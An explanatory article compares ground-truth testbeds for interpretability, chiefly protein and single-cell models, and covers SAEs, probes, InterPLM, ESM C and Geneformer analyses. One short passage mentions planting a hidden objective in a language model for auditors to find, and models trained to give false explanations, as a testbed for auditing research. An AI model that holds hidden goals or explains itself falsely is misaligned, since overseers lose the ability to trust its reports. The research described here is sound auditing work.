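# Biological models compared with other ground-truth testbeds for interpretability

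## Why interpretability methods need something to be checked against

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network has learned and how it arrives at its output. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the output fits the data. Engineers choose the training procedure but not what the finished weights compute, and they mostly do not know what that is. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that examines the network's internal numbers as well as its inputs and outputs.

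Interpretability methods produce claims, such as that a certain pattern of numbers inside a model represents French text. Such a claim can be plausible and still wrong. Researchers can score a method only where they already know part of the right answer. A model or dataset that meets this condition is called a testbed, and the known facts are its answer key.

### Activations, features and superposition

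When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) studies ESM-2-8M, a small protein model with six layers, each of which produces 320 activations for every amino acid in a sequence. The weights stay fixed after training while the activations change with each input, so researchers examine the activations to find out what the network has detected in a particular input.

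A feature is a property of the input that the activations encode. For the word "dog", for example, a language model may encode "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*). A stricter definition has proved difficult. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three and commits to none. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which is far too broad. The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes any that a network has discovered but people have not, such as a chemical structure that the protein-folding model AlphaFold might rely on before any chemist recognised it. The third counts whatever a sufficiently large network would reliably give a neuron of its own, which the paper acknowledges is slightly circular.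 *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds the causal condition that strengthening or suppressing a feature should change the behaviour that goes with the concept. Some testbeds avoid the dispute because their makers put chosen properties, the true features, into the activations themselves.

Most methods assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. For example, networks represent words as lists of numbers, and subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king", then adding the list for "woman", gives a result that points towards "queen". If feature *i* has direction W*ᵢ* and strength x*ᵢ*, the activations are the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … over all features present.

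A layer with *n* activations can hold only *n* directions at right angles to each other. If the directions may deviate a little from right angles, the number that fit grows exponentially with *n*. A layer in superposition encodes more features than it has dimensions, using directions that overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition by training a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbours in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a readout of one feature also includes about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) of its neighbour's strength. This interference does little harm because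 two rare features seldom occur together.

Superposition would explain why single neurons often respond to unrelated inputs, such as French text and Base64-encoded text. Barez and colleagues point out that it remains a hypothesis in large language models, since such neurons can also arise in networks that have enough neurons to represent each feature separately.

### Sparse autoencoders and probes

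If features share neurons, inspecting neurons one by one will not separate them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to. Its encoder turns the activations *h* into a much longer list *z* in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation *ĥ* of the original from that list. Training minimises

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

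ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the W and b terms are the SAE's own weights. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the entries of *z*, a penalty that pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Counting the non-zero entries would match the aim more closely, but the count changes in jumps, so it gives no gradient to train on. The SAE could also lower the penalty without making *z* sparser, by shrinking every entry and lengthening the decoder's directions to compensate, so researchers usually fix those directions at length one.

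Each column of W_dec, the decoder matrix of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), is one direction in a learned dictionary, and that direction together with its activation is an SAE feature. Simon and Zou decomposed ESM-2-8M's 320 activations into 10,420 SAE features, some of which fire at the binding sites of kinases, a family of enzymes. Because the training loss doesn't depend on meaning, an SAE feature might not match a true feature or a named concept.

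To use a probe, the researcher first chooses a property, then trains a simple classifier or regressor on labelled examples to predict that property from the activations. To find out whether a layer encodes "French text", for example, the researcher trains a probe on the layer's activations for French and non-French passages and then tests it on new ones. A good score shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

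### Ablation and circuits

Testing whether a network uses a piece of information requires an intervention. In ablation, researchers remove the contribution of one part of the network by overwriting its activations with zeros, an average or values from a different input, then measure how the output changes. For example, they might run a language model on "The capital city of France is" but overwrite one component's activations with those from the same sentence about Italy. If "Paris" becomes less likely, that component mattered to the answer. However, an unchanged output may only mean that a second component carries the same information, and a damaged output may mean that the zeros put the network into a state that did not occur in training.

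A circuit is the set of components and connections that carry out a particular computation. The standard example is the induction circuit in transformers, the networks behind current language models. It uses attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text. One head records at each position which token (a word or piece of a word) came just before. A second head then finds where the current token occurred earlier and raises the probability of the token that followed it. After "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", the circuit makes "urs" more likely.

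### Why ordinary language models have no answer key

Suppose a researcher reports that a certain SAE feature in a language model detects French text. Checking that claim would require a list of the features the model really has, and no such list exists because the model's algorithm came from training and nobody wrote it. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Tracr* that researchers often cannot tell whether an interpretation succeeded, and Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, attributes the difficulty of comparing SAEs to the same lack of ground truth. Barez and colleagues also leave open the possibility that there is no single right explanation to find, since two descriptions at different levels of detail can both fit every experiment.

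In place of an answer key, researchers use substitutes. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which concerns SAEs for particular subject domains, relies on the three usual ones:

- Reconstruction error. How much of the variation in the activations does the SAE recover, and how well does the language model still predict text when *ĥ* replaces *h*?
- Sparsity, meaning the average number of SAE features active on an input.
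- Labels written by another language model. One model reads passages on which an SAE feature fires and writes a description. A second model receives the description and predicts whether the feature will fire on other passages.

None of these compares the SAE with the network's own features. In an example that Elhage and colleagues use for another purpose, "cat" and "car" seem to be features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" seem to be mixtures. Both pairs of directions span the same plane, so either can rebuild the same activations, and reconstruction error alone cannot distinguish them. A sparsity penalty can favour the first pair if cats and cars usually appear separately, because that pair then needs one active entry where the second needs two. But if cats and cars always appeared together, the same penalty would favour "cat plus car". The preference for sparse answers is an assumption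 about networks, and a low loss does not confirm it.

A written label that predicts when an SAE feature fires describes that feature well, but the language model may still contain nothing that corresponds to the feature. Human ratings don't solve this problem, and Simon and Zou call the assessment of interpretability subjective. The scores can also be noisy, as Chanin found for several in common use. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) assesses four families of methods, including SAEs and probes, for falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and no family currently meets all three standards.

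### Precision, recall and F1

With an answer key, scoring becomes simple arithmetic. Precision is the share of a detector's firings that are right. Recall is the share of real cases that it catches. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Suppose a researcher suspects that an SAE feature detects binding sites:

- The test proteins contain 1,000 amino acids, and the answer key marks 50 of them as binding sites.
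- The feature fires on 40 amino acids, of which 30 are among the marked ones.
- Precision = 30 / 40 = 0.75
- Recall = 30 / 50 = 0.60
- F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because a feature that never fired would be right on 950 of 1,000 amino acids. F1 would also be low for a feature that fired everywhere. That feature would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.05, so its F1 would be about 0.10, whereas the ordinary average of precision and recall would be 0.53.

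Precision and recall are worth reading separately because high precision with low recall may mean that the feature is narrower than the concept. Rai and colleagues give the example of neurons that score this way on "French text" because they encode French nouns.

### Five testbeds and four criteria

Biological models are the first candidate. Protein language models train on amino acid sequences, and single-cell models train on measurements of gene activity in individual cells. Biologists have already catalogued part of what these models might learn. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) describes the results so far as promising for proteins and more cautionary for Geneformer and scGPT, two single-cell models.

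Toy models and synthetic data contain features that researchers put there on purpose, like the five in the pentagon. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) scales this up to 16,384 features with known directions in a 768-dimensional space. Some tend to fire together, and some can fire only when a more general feature does.

Software calculates a compiled transformer's weights from a human-readable program, without training. Lindner and colleagues built Tracr, a compiler that does this, and *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) supplies 121 programs with their weights.

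Networks trained on Othello and chess receive only records of moves, but the rules of the game determine where every piece is after each move. Researchers can therefore compare SAE features with the known board position, and Simon and Zou think protein annotations could be used in a similar way.

Finally, developers can train a hidden goal or habit, called a planted objective, into a language model and ask auditors to find it. *Pando* (2026) takes a similar approach. It trains models to follow a known decision tree and to give truthful explanations, false ones or none, so that a method gets no credit for what an auditor could have learned by asking the model.

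Four criteria help evaluate these testbeds. One is the completeness of the answer key, meaning how much of the right answer researchers have. They know every direction in synthetic data, whereas a protein database contains only what biologists have found so far.

Validation is circular when the answer key shares a source or an assumption with the method or the model, because some agreement is then guaranteed. For example, SAEs assume that activations are sparse sums of directions, and SynthSAEBench generates its activations that way. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and treat their benchmark as a lower bound, since an SAE that fails even when its assumption holds is unlikely to work on a real language model. Running the method on a network with random weights is a separate safeguard against high scores that don't depend on what the network learned.

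Realism is how closely a testbed resembles the models and behaviours the method will eventually be used on. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks to real ones. Cost covers expert labour as well as computing, and Simon and Zou note that interpreting biological features takes domain expertise. Completeness and realism tend to conflict, since the more of a network its makers specify by hand, the less it resembles a trained one.

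### Facts about the model and facts about the world

Answer keys also differ in what they describe. One program that Tracr compiles computes, at each position in a sequence, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The compiled network stores its intermediate values in a 14-dimensional vector. Twelve dimensions hold the input, one marks whether the current token is "x", and one holds the fraction. One layer computes the marker, and an attention head then averages it over the positions so far. All of this is ground truth about the model, so a method meant to recover the network's variables has failed if it misses the marker.

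A binding site, the place on a protein where another molecule attaches, is ground truth about the protein, not about what ESM-2 has learned. The network may have learned to represent the site, something that tends to accompany it, or neither. Simon and Zou cite evidence that protein models mainly store coevolutionary patterns, meaning positions that change together over the course of evolution, and not the underlying physics. So when no SAE feature matches the binding site, either the SAE is poor or the network never encoded the site, and knowing where the site is cannot show which explanation is right.

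A match between a model's internals and known biology also needs careful interpretation. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, reports that up to 51% of the attention in some heads of protein models falls on binding sites, against a background of 4.8%, but adds that such correlations do not prove that a model relies on protein structure for its predictions. Conversely, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns against assuming that a mechanism found inside a model is also a mechanism in the science the model was trained on, and recommends treating it as a hypothesis for independent experiments.

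Synthetic features belong with the compiled program. An Othello position belongs with the binding site, because it is a fact about the game, and a network might predict moves well without tracking the whole board. Planted objectives fit neither group neatly. The developers know which objective they trained for and can check from the model's behaviour whether the training worked, but they do not know which activations represent the objective.

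## Protein models checked against annotation databases

Researchers have scored SAE features in protein models against several hundred kinds of known fact, including binding sites. The best-developed example is InterPLM (Simon and Zou, preprint 2024, *Nature Methods* 2025). It is also the strongest argument for biology as a testbed, because the network it studies belongs to a family that biologists already use, and the features are checked against annotations of individual protein positions that biologists compiled for their own purposes.

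### What the model predicts and what the database records

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string with one letter for each. The string for insulin, for example, begins MALWMRLLPLLA. A protein language model treats each letter as a token. ESM-2, the family that InterPLM studies, ranges from 8 million to 15 billion weights, and its training data are bare sequences. The training procedure hides about 15% of the letters, and the model assigns a probability to each possible amino acid at every hidden position, using the visible letters on both sides. Training minimises

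loss = −(1/|M|) Σ log p(xᵢ | visible letters), summed over the positions i in M

where M is the set of hidden positions and xᵢ is the true amino acid at position i.

Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution, so a model that picks up these dependencies guesses better, even though no term in this loss refers to structure or function. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee, 2026) cites evidence that such models recover contact maps, which record the pairs of positions that lie close together after folding.

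Swiss-Prot is the part of the UniProt protein database that human curators have reviewed. Each entry gives a protein's sequence and lists what biologists know about particular positions in it. Subtilisin Carlsberg, an enzyme that cuts other proteins, has a full sequence of 379 amino acids, and UniProt marks positions 137, 168 and 325 as its active site, where the chemical reaction takes place. Other annotations cover stretches of the sequence, such as domains, which often fold and work as a unit and can be hundreds of amino acids long, and motifs, which may be only a few amino acids long. ESM-2 isn't trained on these annotations, so it can't match them by repeating what it was given. However, curators infer some annotations from similar sequences, and ESM-2 trains on those sequences too.

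### How InterPLM scores a feature

Simon and Zou worked with ESM-2-8M, the smallest model in the family:

1. They ran 5 million randomly chosen proteins through the model and recorded the activations after each of its six layers.
2. They trained 20 SAEs per layer with different settings and kept one. Each SAE has 32 features for every activation, which makes 32 × 320 = 10,240. (The preprint also gives the number as 10,420, apparently a slip.)
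3. They divided each feature's activations by the highest value it reached in 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins, so that every feature runs from 0 to 1.
4. They converted these values into "on" or "off" at five thresholds: 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8.
5. They turned Swiss-Prot annotations into yes-or-no labels for each amino acid and kept the 433 concepts that occurred often enough to score.
6. They compared features with concepts on 25,000 proteins, using whichever threshold gave the highest F1, and noted every pair with an F1 above 0.5. They then scored those pairs on another 25,000 proteins and counted only the ones that exceeded 0.5 again.

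The second round of scoring is essential because 10,240 features, 433 concepts and five thresholds give about 22 million comparisons per layer, and some would succeed by chance.

The final counts may still be optimistic. Simon and Zou chose which SAE to keep by how well its best features matched the concepts, so the counts describe the SAE that agreed best with Swiss-Prot rather than a typical one. They also split the proteins at random, which can put close relatives in both halves and make it easy for a feature that detects a single family to pass the second round. Setlur and colleagues, who study the same model, took at most one protein from each cluster of similar sequences.

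### Recall by domain

The ordinary definition of recall caused a problem. One SAE feature, f/7653, fires on two positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain, which belongs to a group of enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. The test proteins included 45 of these domains, and the feature found both positions in all of them:

- Precision = 1.0, because the feature fired only inside the annotated domains.
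- Recall per amino acid = 0.011. The feature fired on 90 amino acids, and the 45 domains together contain roughly 8,200.
- F1 = 2 × 1.0 × 0.011 / (1.0 + 0.011) = 0.02

By this measure an almost perfect detector of tyrosine recombinases fails completely. Simon and Zou therefore kept precision per amino acid but changed recall to

recall = domains with at least one correct firing / all domains

The feature fired correctly in 45 domains out of 45, so its recall became 1.0 and its F1 also became 1.0.

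The change is reasonable, since Swiss-Prot often labels a whole region while the network may respond to a few informative positions within it. But a match now means that the feature fires somewhere in most examples of the domain. The score does not show how much of the domain the feature covers, or which part, so many features can get the same label by firing in different places.

The F1 cut-off of 0.5 is also more lenient than it looks. When recall is 1.0, F1 equals 2p / (p + 1), where p is precision, so it exceeds 0.5 when p exceeds one third. A feature could therefore match a concept even if almost two thirds of its firings fell outside that concept. A recall of 1.0 is also much easier to reach for a long domain, where one hit among 180 amino acids is enough, than for an active site of a single amino acid, where the new rule makes no difference.

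Simon and Zou labelled three features as detectors of the TonB-dependent receptor, a type of beta barrel (a sheet of protein rolled into a tube). The first has an F1 of 0.998 and is specific to these receptors. The other two, at 0.793 and 0.611, also fire on other beta barrels. "Beta barrel" would be a better label for the third. If it has perfect recall, its F1 implies a precision of 0.44, so more than half of its firings are outside the concept in its current label.

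### SAE features against neurons

In the best layer, 2,548 SAE features matched at least one concept, compared with at most 46 of the model's neurons. The SAE features covered up to 143 concepts and the neurons up to 15. The SAE feature count depends on the version of the paper. *From conservation scores to language models*, which cites the journal article, gives 2,309 and the same figures for neurons and concepts.

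The raw counts exaggerate the difference because an SAE has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons. About 25% of SAE features matched (23% with the later figure), compared with 14% of neurons. The number of concepts matched is more informative because near-duplicate features cannot raise it. A larger set of features is still more likely to include a good match for each concept, but size alone does not explain the result, because SAEs of the same size found none of these concepts when Simon and Zou shuffled the network's weights. They conclude that ESM-2 stores most concepts in superposition.

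Some features are more specific than the annotations they match. In one group of kinase features, one fires on the helix and sheet just before the catalytic loop, and others fire on separate regions near the loop. Swiss-Prot labels all of these regions as parts of the same binding site.

A match shows that a feature and a concept coincide, not that the model uses the feature. Simon and Zou tested whether the model uses its features in one simple case. In collagen-like stretches, every third amino acid is glycine, and some SAE features activate with the same spacing. The researchers raised the activation of these features at a single glycine and hid the amino acid three places further on. The model then gave glycine a higher probability at both positions. Features that activate on any glycine affected only the position where the researchers intervened. This is good causal evidence for the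 periodic features, but nobody has run a comparable test on the thousands of other matches. The matches also come from positions where the model could see the amino acid, whereas it was trained to predict hidden ones.

### Questions from a public review

A review on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, was mostly favourable but raised several objections.

One limitation was that Simon and Zou had used only the smallest ESM-2 model. Their revised abstract addresses this limitation by adding a version with 650 million weights, in which they found substantially more interpretable concepts. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained SAEs on the 3-billion-weight version.

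The reviewers also questioned the practical value of the features. One SAE feature had fired on a protein that lacked a Swiss-Prot label for the Nudix box, a short motif, and another database confirmed that the motif was there. The reviewers asked whether BLAST, the standard program for finding similar sequences, would have supplied the same label, and whether TrEMBL, the computer-annotated part of UniProt, already contained it. If so, researchers could have found the motif with a much simpler tool.

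Their most important question for a testbed was whether a binding-site feature would still fire on a related protein that had lost its function. If it does, the feature detects the protein family rather than the working site, and its Swiss-Prot label is misleading. They also found the glycine experiment too easy, because the pattern is visible in the sequence. The revised abstract does not address these points, but later work on other models is relevant to the BLAST comparison and the problem of non-functional relatives.

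### ESM C and machine-written labels

ESM C, from the research organisation Biohub, is the latest model in the ESM family. According to Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders*, the most heavily studied SAE reads layer 60 of the 6-billion-parameter version. It has 16,384 features and keeps the 64 largest activations at each amino acid, setting the rest to zero. This fixes the sparsity, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty. The number of features, or dictionary size, affects what each feature means. Biohub explains that a small dictionary might have one feature for all metal-binding sites, and a larger one might have separate features for zinc fingers, iron–sulfur clusters and calcium-binding loops. The number of features that match a database therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the researchers choose.

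Simon and Zou asked a language model to describe a sample of features. Biohub later used AI agents to describe every feature. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5 wrote the descriptions, and count 3,096 of structural motifs, 2,984 of sites that bind other molecules and 1,189 of catalytic functions.

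Hu and colleagues then used the features to predict which reaction an enzyme catalyzes, choosing among 161 classes. A linear classifier given only a list of each protein's 64 most active features was right for 78.9% of 974 test enzymes. BLAST, which copies the class of the most similar training protein, was right for 80.5%. The linear classifier reached 85.6% when it also received the activation strengths.

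The answer to the reviewers' question about BLAST is mixed. For most enzymes, a BLAST search does about as well as the list of features. But BLAST found no relative for 123 of the test enzymes, and for those the classifier's first five guesses included the correct class 62.1% of the time. In a harder test, Hu and colleagues withheld a whole class and asked only for the broader group it belongs to. Using the features gave the correct group in 47.7% of cases, compared with 26.6% for a classifier that used three-letter fragments of the sequence and 14.3% for random guessing.

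None of these scores tests the feature descriptions, because the classifier uses only the activations. Better evidence is that the descriptions of the most informative features agree with textbook chemistry. For example, the description of the top feature for hydrolases, enzymes that split molecules with water, refers to the catalytic triad, the arrangement of three amino acids that many hydrolases use. But that feature supplies at most a few per cent of the information needed to identify the class, and agreement on a handful of top features is weak evidence for the accuracy of the other 16,000 descriptions.

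### Sites or families

*From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on ESM-2 independently of InterPLM and found that the model represents a protein with both generic features and features specific to one protein family.

Biologists know some of the sequence patterns that determine whether a protein withstands heat and where in the cell it ends up. Adams and colleagues also used this knowledge to check SAE features. They trained linear probes to predict the two properties from the features, and some of the features the probes relied on corresponded to known patterns. This check is a useful complement to InterPLM because it starts from a property of the whole protein and tests whether the method can identify the parts responsible. Adams and colleagues suggest that predictive features with no known function may point to unknown mechanisms,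 but a probe can also rely on a feature that merely accompanies the cause.

Lu, Bau and Jin (2026), in *RumiFold*, provide evidence on how common family detectors are. RumiFold is a chat model that receives the output of ESM C, folds the protein and answers questions about it. They trained SAEs on both ESM C's output and RumiFold's internal representation, then compared the features with 562 Swiss-Prot concepts for individual amino acids and 8,714 for whole proteins. They labelled a feature only if it predicted a concept in new proteins more accurately than an untrained dictionary with the same number of features. About a fifth of the ESM C features qualified, whereas Biohub's SAE of the same size has a written description for every feature.

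Most of the labelled features in RumiFold were detectors of a family or domain that fired on a few amino acids in each member, much like the recombinase feature in InterPLM. Only about one in a hundred was specific to a kind of amino acid or site, such as the histidines that bind ubiquinone (F1 0.96) or the cysteines in disulfide bonds (0.75). Lu and colleagues also counted how many concepts had a dedicated feature:

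| Swiss-Prot concepts | ESM C | RumiFold before training on function terms | RumiFold after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 active sites | 7 | 13 | 19 |
| 141 binding sites | 17 | 32 | 35 |
| 179 domains, repeats and motifs | 37 | 50 | 64 |

The table shows why the testbed is useful. Because the researchers used the same answer key and SAE size for each network, they could see that further training gave a network more features for functional sites. Still, few sites have a feature of their own in any of the three networks.

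Probes on ESM-2 give similar results. Lu and colleagues report the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision over all levels of recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. A probe on the last layer of the 650-million-parameter model scored 0.87 at locating active sites in one test, but only 0.15 in another where the proteins came from different families than the training examples. Most of what the probe had learned about active sites was evidently specific to the families it had trained on.

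Lu and colleagues' experiment with damaged enzymes comes closest to addressing the reviewers' question about non-functional relatives. They took 1,037 enzymes and replaced the catalytic amino acids and their immediate neighbours with alanine, which cannot do the same chemistry. RumiFold still classed 67% of the enzymes as catalytic, compared with 97% when the same number of amino acids were replaced at random. The active site therefore affects the model's answers, but for about two enzymes in three the rest of the protein is enough for the model to class it as catalytic. Changing a single amino acid had even less effect. Of 699 such changes that UniProt records as reducing or abolishing activity, 12% altered the model's answer, compared with 7% of 475 that UniProt records as harmless. These results concern the model's answers, not individual SAE features, but they make it risky to assume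 that a feature with an active-site label responds to a working active site.

### Geometry in place of database labels

Simon and Zou named structure-predicting models as the next step. In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) took that step with ESMFold, which passes ESM-2's activations through 48 further blocks to compute a folded structure. They asked a language model to name each feature and decide whether it reflected a biological concept or just a type of amino acid. To check those decisions, they recorded how often a single amino acid dominated.

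The researchers used the protein's structure as ground truth for relations between amino acids. They trained a probe on ESM-2's last layer to predict which pairs are in contact. Adding the SAE features from ESMFold raised the probe's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a true pair above a false one, by 0.318. Properties of single amino acids were already readable from ESM-2, so a database of site labels would have missed most of what ESMFold's later blocks contribute.

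Setlur and colleagues used geometry to study the same small model as InterPLM. For each position, they took a window of 21 amino acids and calculated 44 numbers describing how the chain bends and twists, what lies near it and roughly which amino acids it contains. They then trained one classifier per SAE feature to predict from these numbers where the feature fires. As a control, they shuffled the firing positions within each protein 100 times and recalculated the classifier's score.

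In layer 4, geometry predicted 92.8% of features better than the shuffled versions did. For labels from InterPro, a database that combines several collections of domain and family annotations, the figure was 61.5%. But predictions can beat a shuffled control and still be poor. Features fire on about 1% of amino acids, so a random classifier has an area under the precision–recall curve of about 0.01, and a score of 0.05 can be highly significant while explaining very little. Of the geometrically annotated features in layer 4, 82% scored below 0.3 and only 6% above 0.6, so geometry describes few of them well.

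It is more useful for separating features that share a label. Four features in layer 4 all carry the InterPro label "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain", but each fires on a different part of the domain, and on most shared proteins their positions do not overlap. InterPLM's rule would not distinguish them, because it requires only one hit per domain from each feature. Setlur and colleagues could tell features apart by geometry in about 78% of the 578 InterPro families in that layer, counting two features as distinct if their classifiers relied on different measurements.

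Setlur and colleagues also ablated features to see whether the model's predicted contacts changed. For one feature associated with long-range contacts, the predictions shifted steadily as they reduced it from full strength to zero. In a larger test on 200 features and 947 proteins, many features shifted the predicted geometry more than matched controls did. The main weakness is that most of the structures are AlphaFold predictions rather than measurements. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the comparison partly circular, and they checked a small subset against experimentally determined structures.

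### Proteins and board games

Simon and Zou compare protein annotations to the boards of chess and Othello. The comparison fits a protein's geometry better than its Swiss-Prot annotations. Every position in a folded chain has a measurable curvature, just as every square on a board is either empty or occupied, but Swiss-Prot contains only what curators have entered.

The need for domain expertise, which Simon and Zou acknowledge, limits the comparison. Most readers can tell from a dozen passages whether a feature fires on French text, but very few could explain why a network might single out two conserved positions in a recombinase. A database replaces the expert only where a feature matches a concept that someone has already defined. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* searched for features linked to heat resistance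 in small antibodies. Some of the features it found pointed to known stabilising positions and others to new candidates, but working out what individual features meant still depended heavily on manual analysis by experts.

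## Single-cell models checked against known gene regulation

Almost all the cells in a body carry the same genes, and a liver cell differs from a neuron mainly in which of them are active. Transcription factors, proteins that raise or lower the activity of genes, control much of this. Biologists can test whether one gene controls another by turning the first one down and measuring the second. Researchers can therefore check models of gene activity against the results of interventions on living cells, which Swiss-Prot does not provide.

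### What Geneformer and scGPT take in and predict

Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA copies of each gene in an individual cell, which shows how active each gene is. Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on such measurements from tens of millions of human cells, with genes in place of words. Geneformer receives a cell as a list of genes sorted by activity, without the amounts. scGPT receives each gene with a number for its activity. Like ESM-2, both models learn by predicting hidden parts of their input, which here are genes or their activity values.

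A model can predict a gene's activity well from other genes without representing which genes control which. Suppose transcription factor A raises the activity of genes B and C. Cells with a lot of B then tend to have a lot of C, a pattern called co-expression, so B helps to predict C even though neither affects the other. *Molecular causality in the advent of foundation models* adds that the training data give little help in telling cause from effect, because most of the cells do not lie on a known path from an earlier state to a later one, whereas word order in a sentence carries some causal information.

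### Databases and knockdown experiments

Researchers use several databases as answer keys. Gene Ontology lists the genes that take part in each biological process, KEGG and Reactome describe pathways (chains of reactions and signals), and STRING records associations between proteins. A match with one of these shows that the model groups genes that work together, but co-expression alone can produce it, because genes with a shared function tend to be active in the same cells. TRRUST covers regulation more directly, since it pairs transcription factors with their target genes. However, it contains only a fraction of the true pairs, and regulation differs between cell types.

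The other ground truth comes from knockdown experiments, which use CRISPR interference (CRISPRi) to lower the activity of a chosen gene. Most of the studies below use a 2022 dataset by Replogle and colleagues that covers about 2,000 knockdowns in more than 640,000 cells of K562, a leukaemia cell line.

A knockdown gives stronger evidence than a curator's label because the experimenter, rather than the rest of the cell, controls when the gene's expression falls. In the example above, knocking down A lowers C, but knocking down B leaves it unchanged. Ablating part of a neural network gives the same kind of evidence, so researchers can compare an intervention on the model with one on the cell.

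Knocking down gene A does not by itself show which genes A controls directly. Gene C's expression may change because A controls D, which controls C. The cell may also compensate for the loss of A, so the expression of a true target barely changes.

### The case for biology as the best real testbed

Ihor Kendiukhov, a computer scientist at the University of Tübingen, wrote in 2026 that biological models are arguably the best real testbed for interpretability methods. When researchers find a circuit in a language model, they often have nothing outside the model to check it against, so they can't say whether it is correct in any deep sense. In a biological model, they can compare a circuit with decades of laboratory work, pathway databases, large knockdown screens and well-studied regulatory networks. Kendiukhov adds that looking inside is more necessary with biological models. People can judge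 a chatbot fairly well by reading its text, but a cell model's outputs, such as a guess at a hidden gene, may reveal very little of what it has learned.

The contrast with language is overstated, since grammar and arithmetic also exist outside a language model. Biology's advantage is that researchers can intervene on the thing the model describes. But the argument also assumes that the model has learned the part of biology it is checked against, and Kendiukhov's own studies cast doubt on that assumption.

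### An atlas of 107,000 features

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained an SAE on every layer of both models. Each SAE has four times as many features as the layer has dimensions, and keeps the 32 largest feature activations at each gene. The training cells were 2,000 untreated K562 cells for Geneformer and 3,000 immune, kidney and lung cells for scGPT. This produced 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. These totals mostly reflect the chosen dictionary size, because Geneformer's 18 SAEs have 4,608 features each, or 82,944 in total, and only 419 of those never fired.

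To label a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activate it most strongly and tested whether any gene set in the five databases was over-represented among them. At least one label was assigned to 52.4% of features in Geneformer and 31.0% in scGPT. One Geneformer feature, for example, activates on CDK1, CDC20 and other genes involved in cell division.

This standard is much looser than InterPLM's. Suppose a pathway contains 100 of the 10,000 genes tested. Twenty random genes would include 0.2 of its members on average, and the chance of including five or more is roughly one in a million. A feature with five of its 20 genes in the pathway therefore passes easily, even though the other 15 are outside it. Raw activations often pass such tests too. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* reports that, in a model called AIDO.Cell, about 64% of SAE features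 had a significant Gene Ontology label. The sensible baseline for that figure is the share of raw activations that had one, which was about 34%.

Kendiukhov also reports that 99.8% of Geneformer's features are invisible to singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to find the directions along which activations vary most, and concludes that the model relies on massive superposition. The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because about 98% of the features would have been invisible whatever the network had learned. A feature counted as visible if its direction had a cosine above 0.7 with one of the top 50 SVD axes. The squared cosines between an axis and a set of perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than 1, so each axis can be that close to at most two of them. The SAE features are nearly perpendicular to each other, so only about 100 of the 4,608 in each layer could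 have matched.

An ablation experiment gives better support for the features. Kendiukhov zeroed 50 well-labelled features in Geneformer's layer 11, one at a time, and measured the change in the model's output. The change was typically 2.36 times as large for genes in the feature's label as for other genes. In scGPT the ratio was 0.98, so both groups changed about equally. The scGPT result is hard to interpret, though, because the original activity values were missing and Kendiukhov gave every gene the value 1.

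In the hardest test, Kendiukhov used knockdown data to compare untreated cells with cells in which one of 100 genes had lower activity. For 92 of these genes, at least one SAE feature changed. Forty-eight of the 100 were transcription factors listed in TRRUST, so their known targets should have been prominent among the features that responded. This was true of only 3 of the 48 (about 6%), below Kendiukhov's 30% threshold for success. The features changed with the state of the cell but did not indicate which genes the transcription factor controls.

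### Tracing effects from one feature to the next

Labels for single features do not show how the model combines them. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, removed one feature at a time and measured the effect on features in later layers:

1. Run a cell through the model and use the SAE to find the activation z of the chosen feature.
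2. Subtract the feature's contribution from the layer's activations: h′ = h − zw, where w is the feature's direction in the decoder.
3. Run the remaining layers on h′, and use their SAEs to find out which later features changed.
4. Repeat this for 200 cells. Record a link if the average change in a later feature is more than half its standard deviation and goes in the same direction in over 70% of cells.

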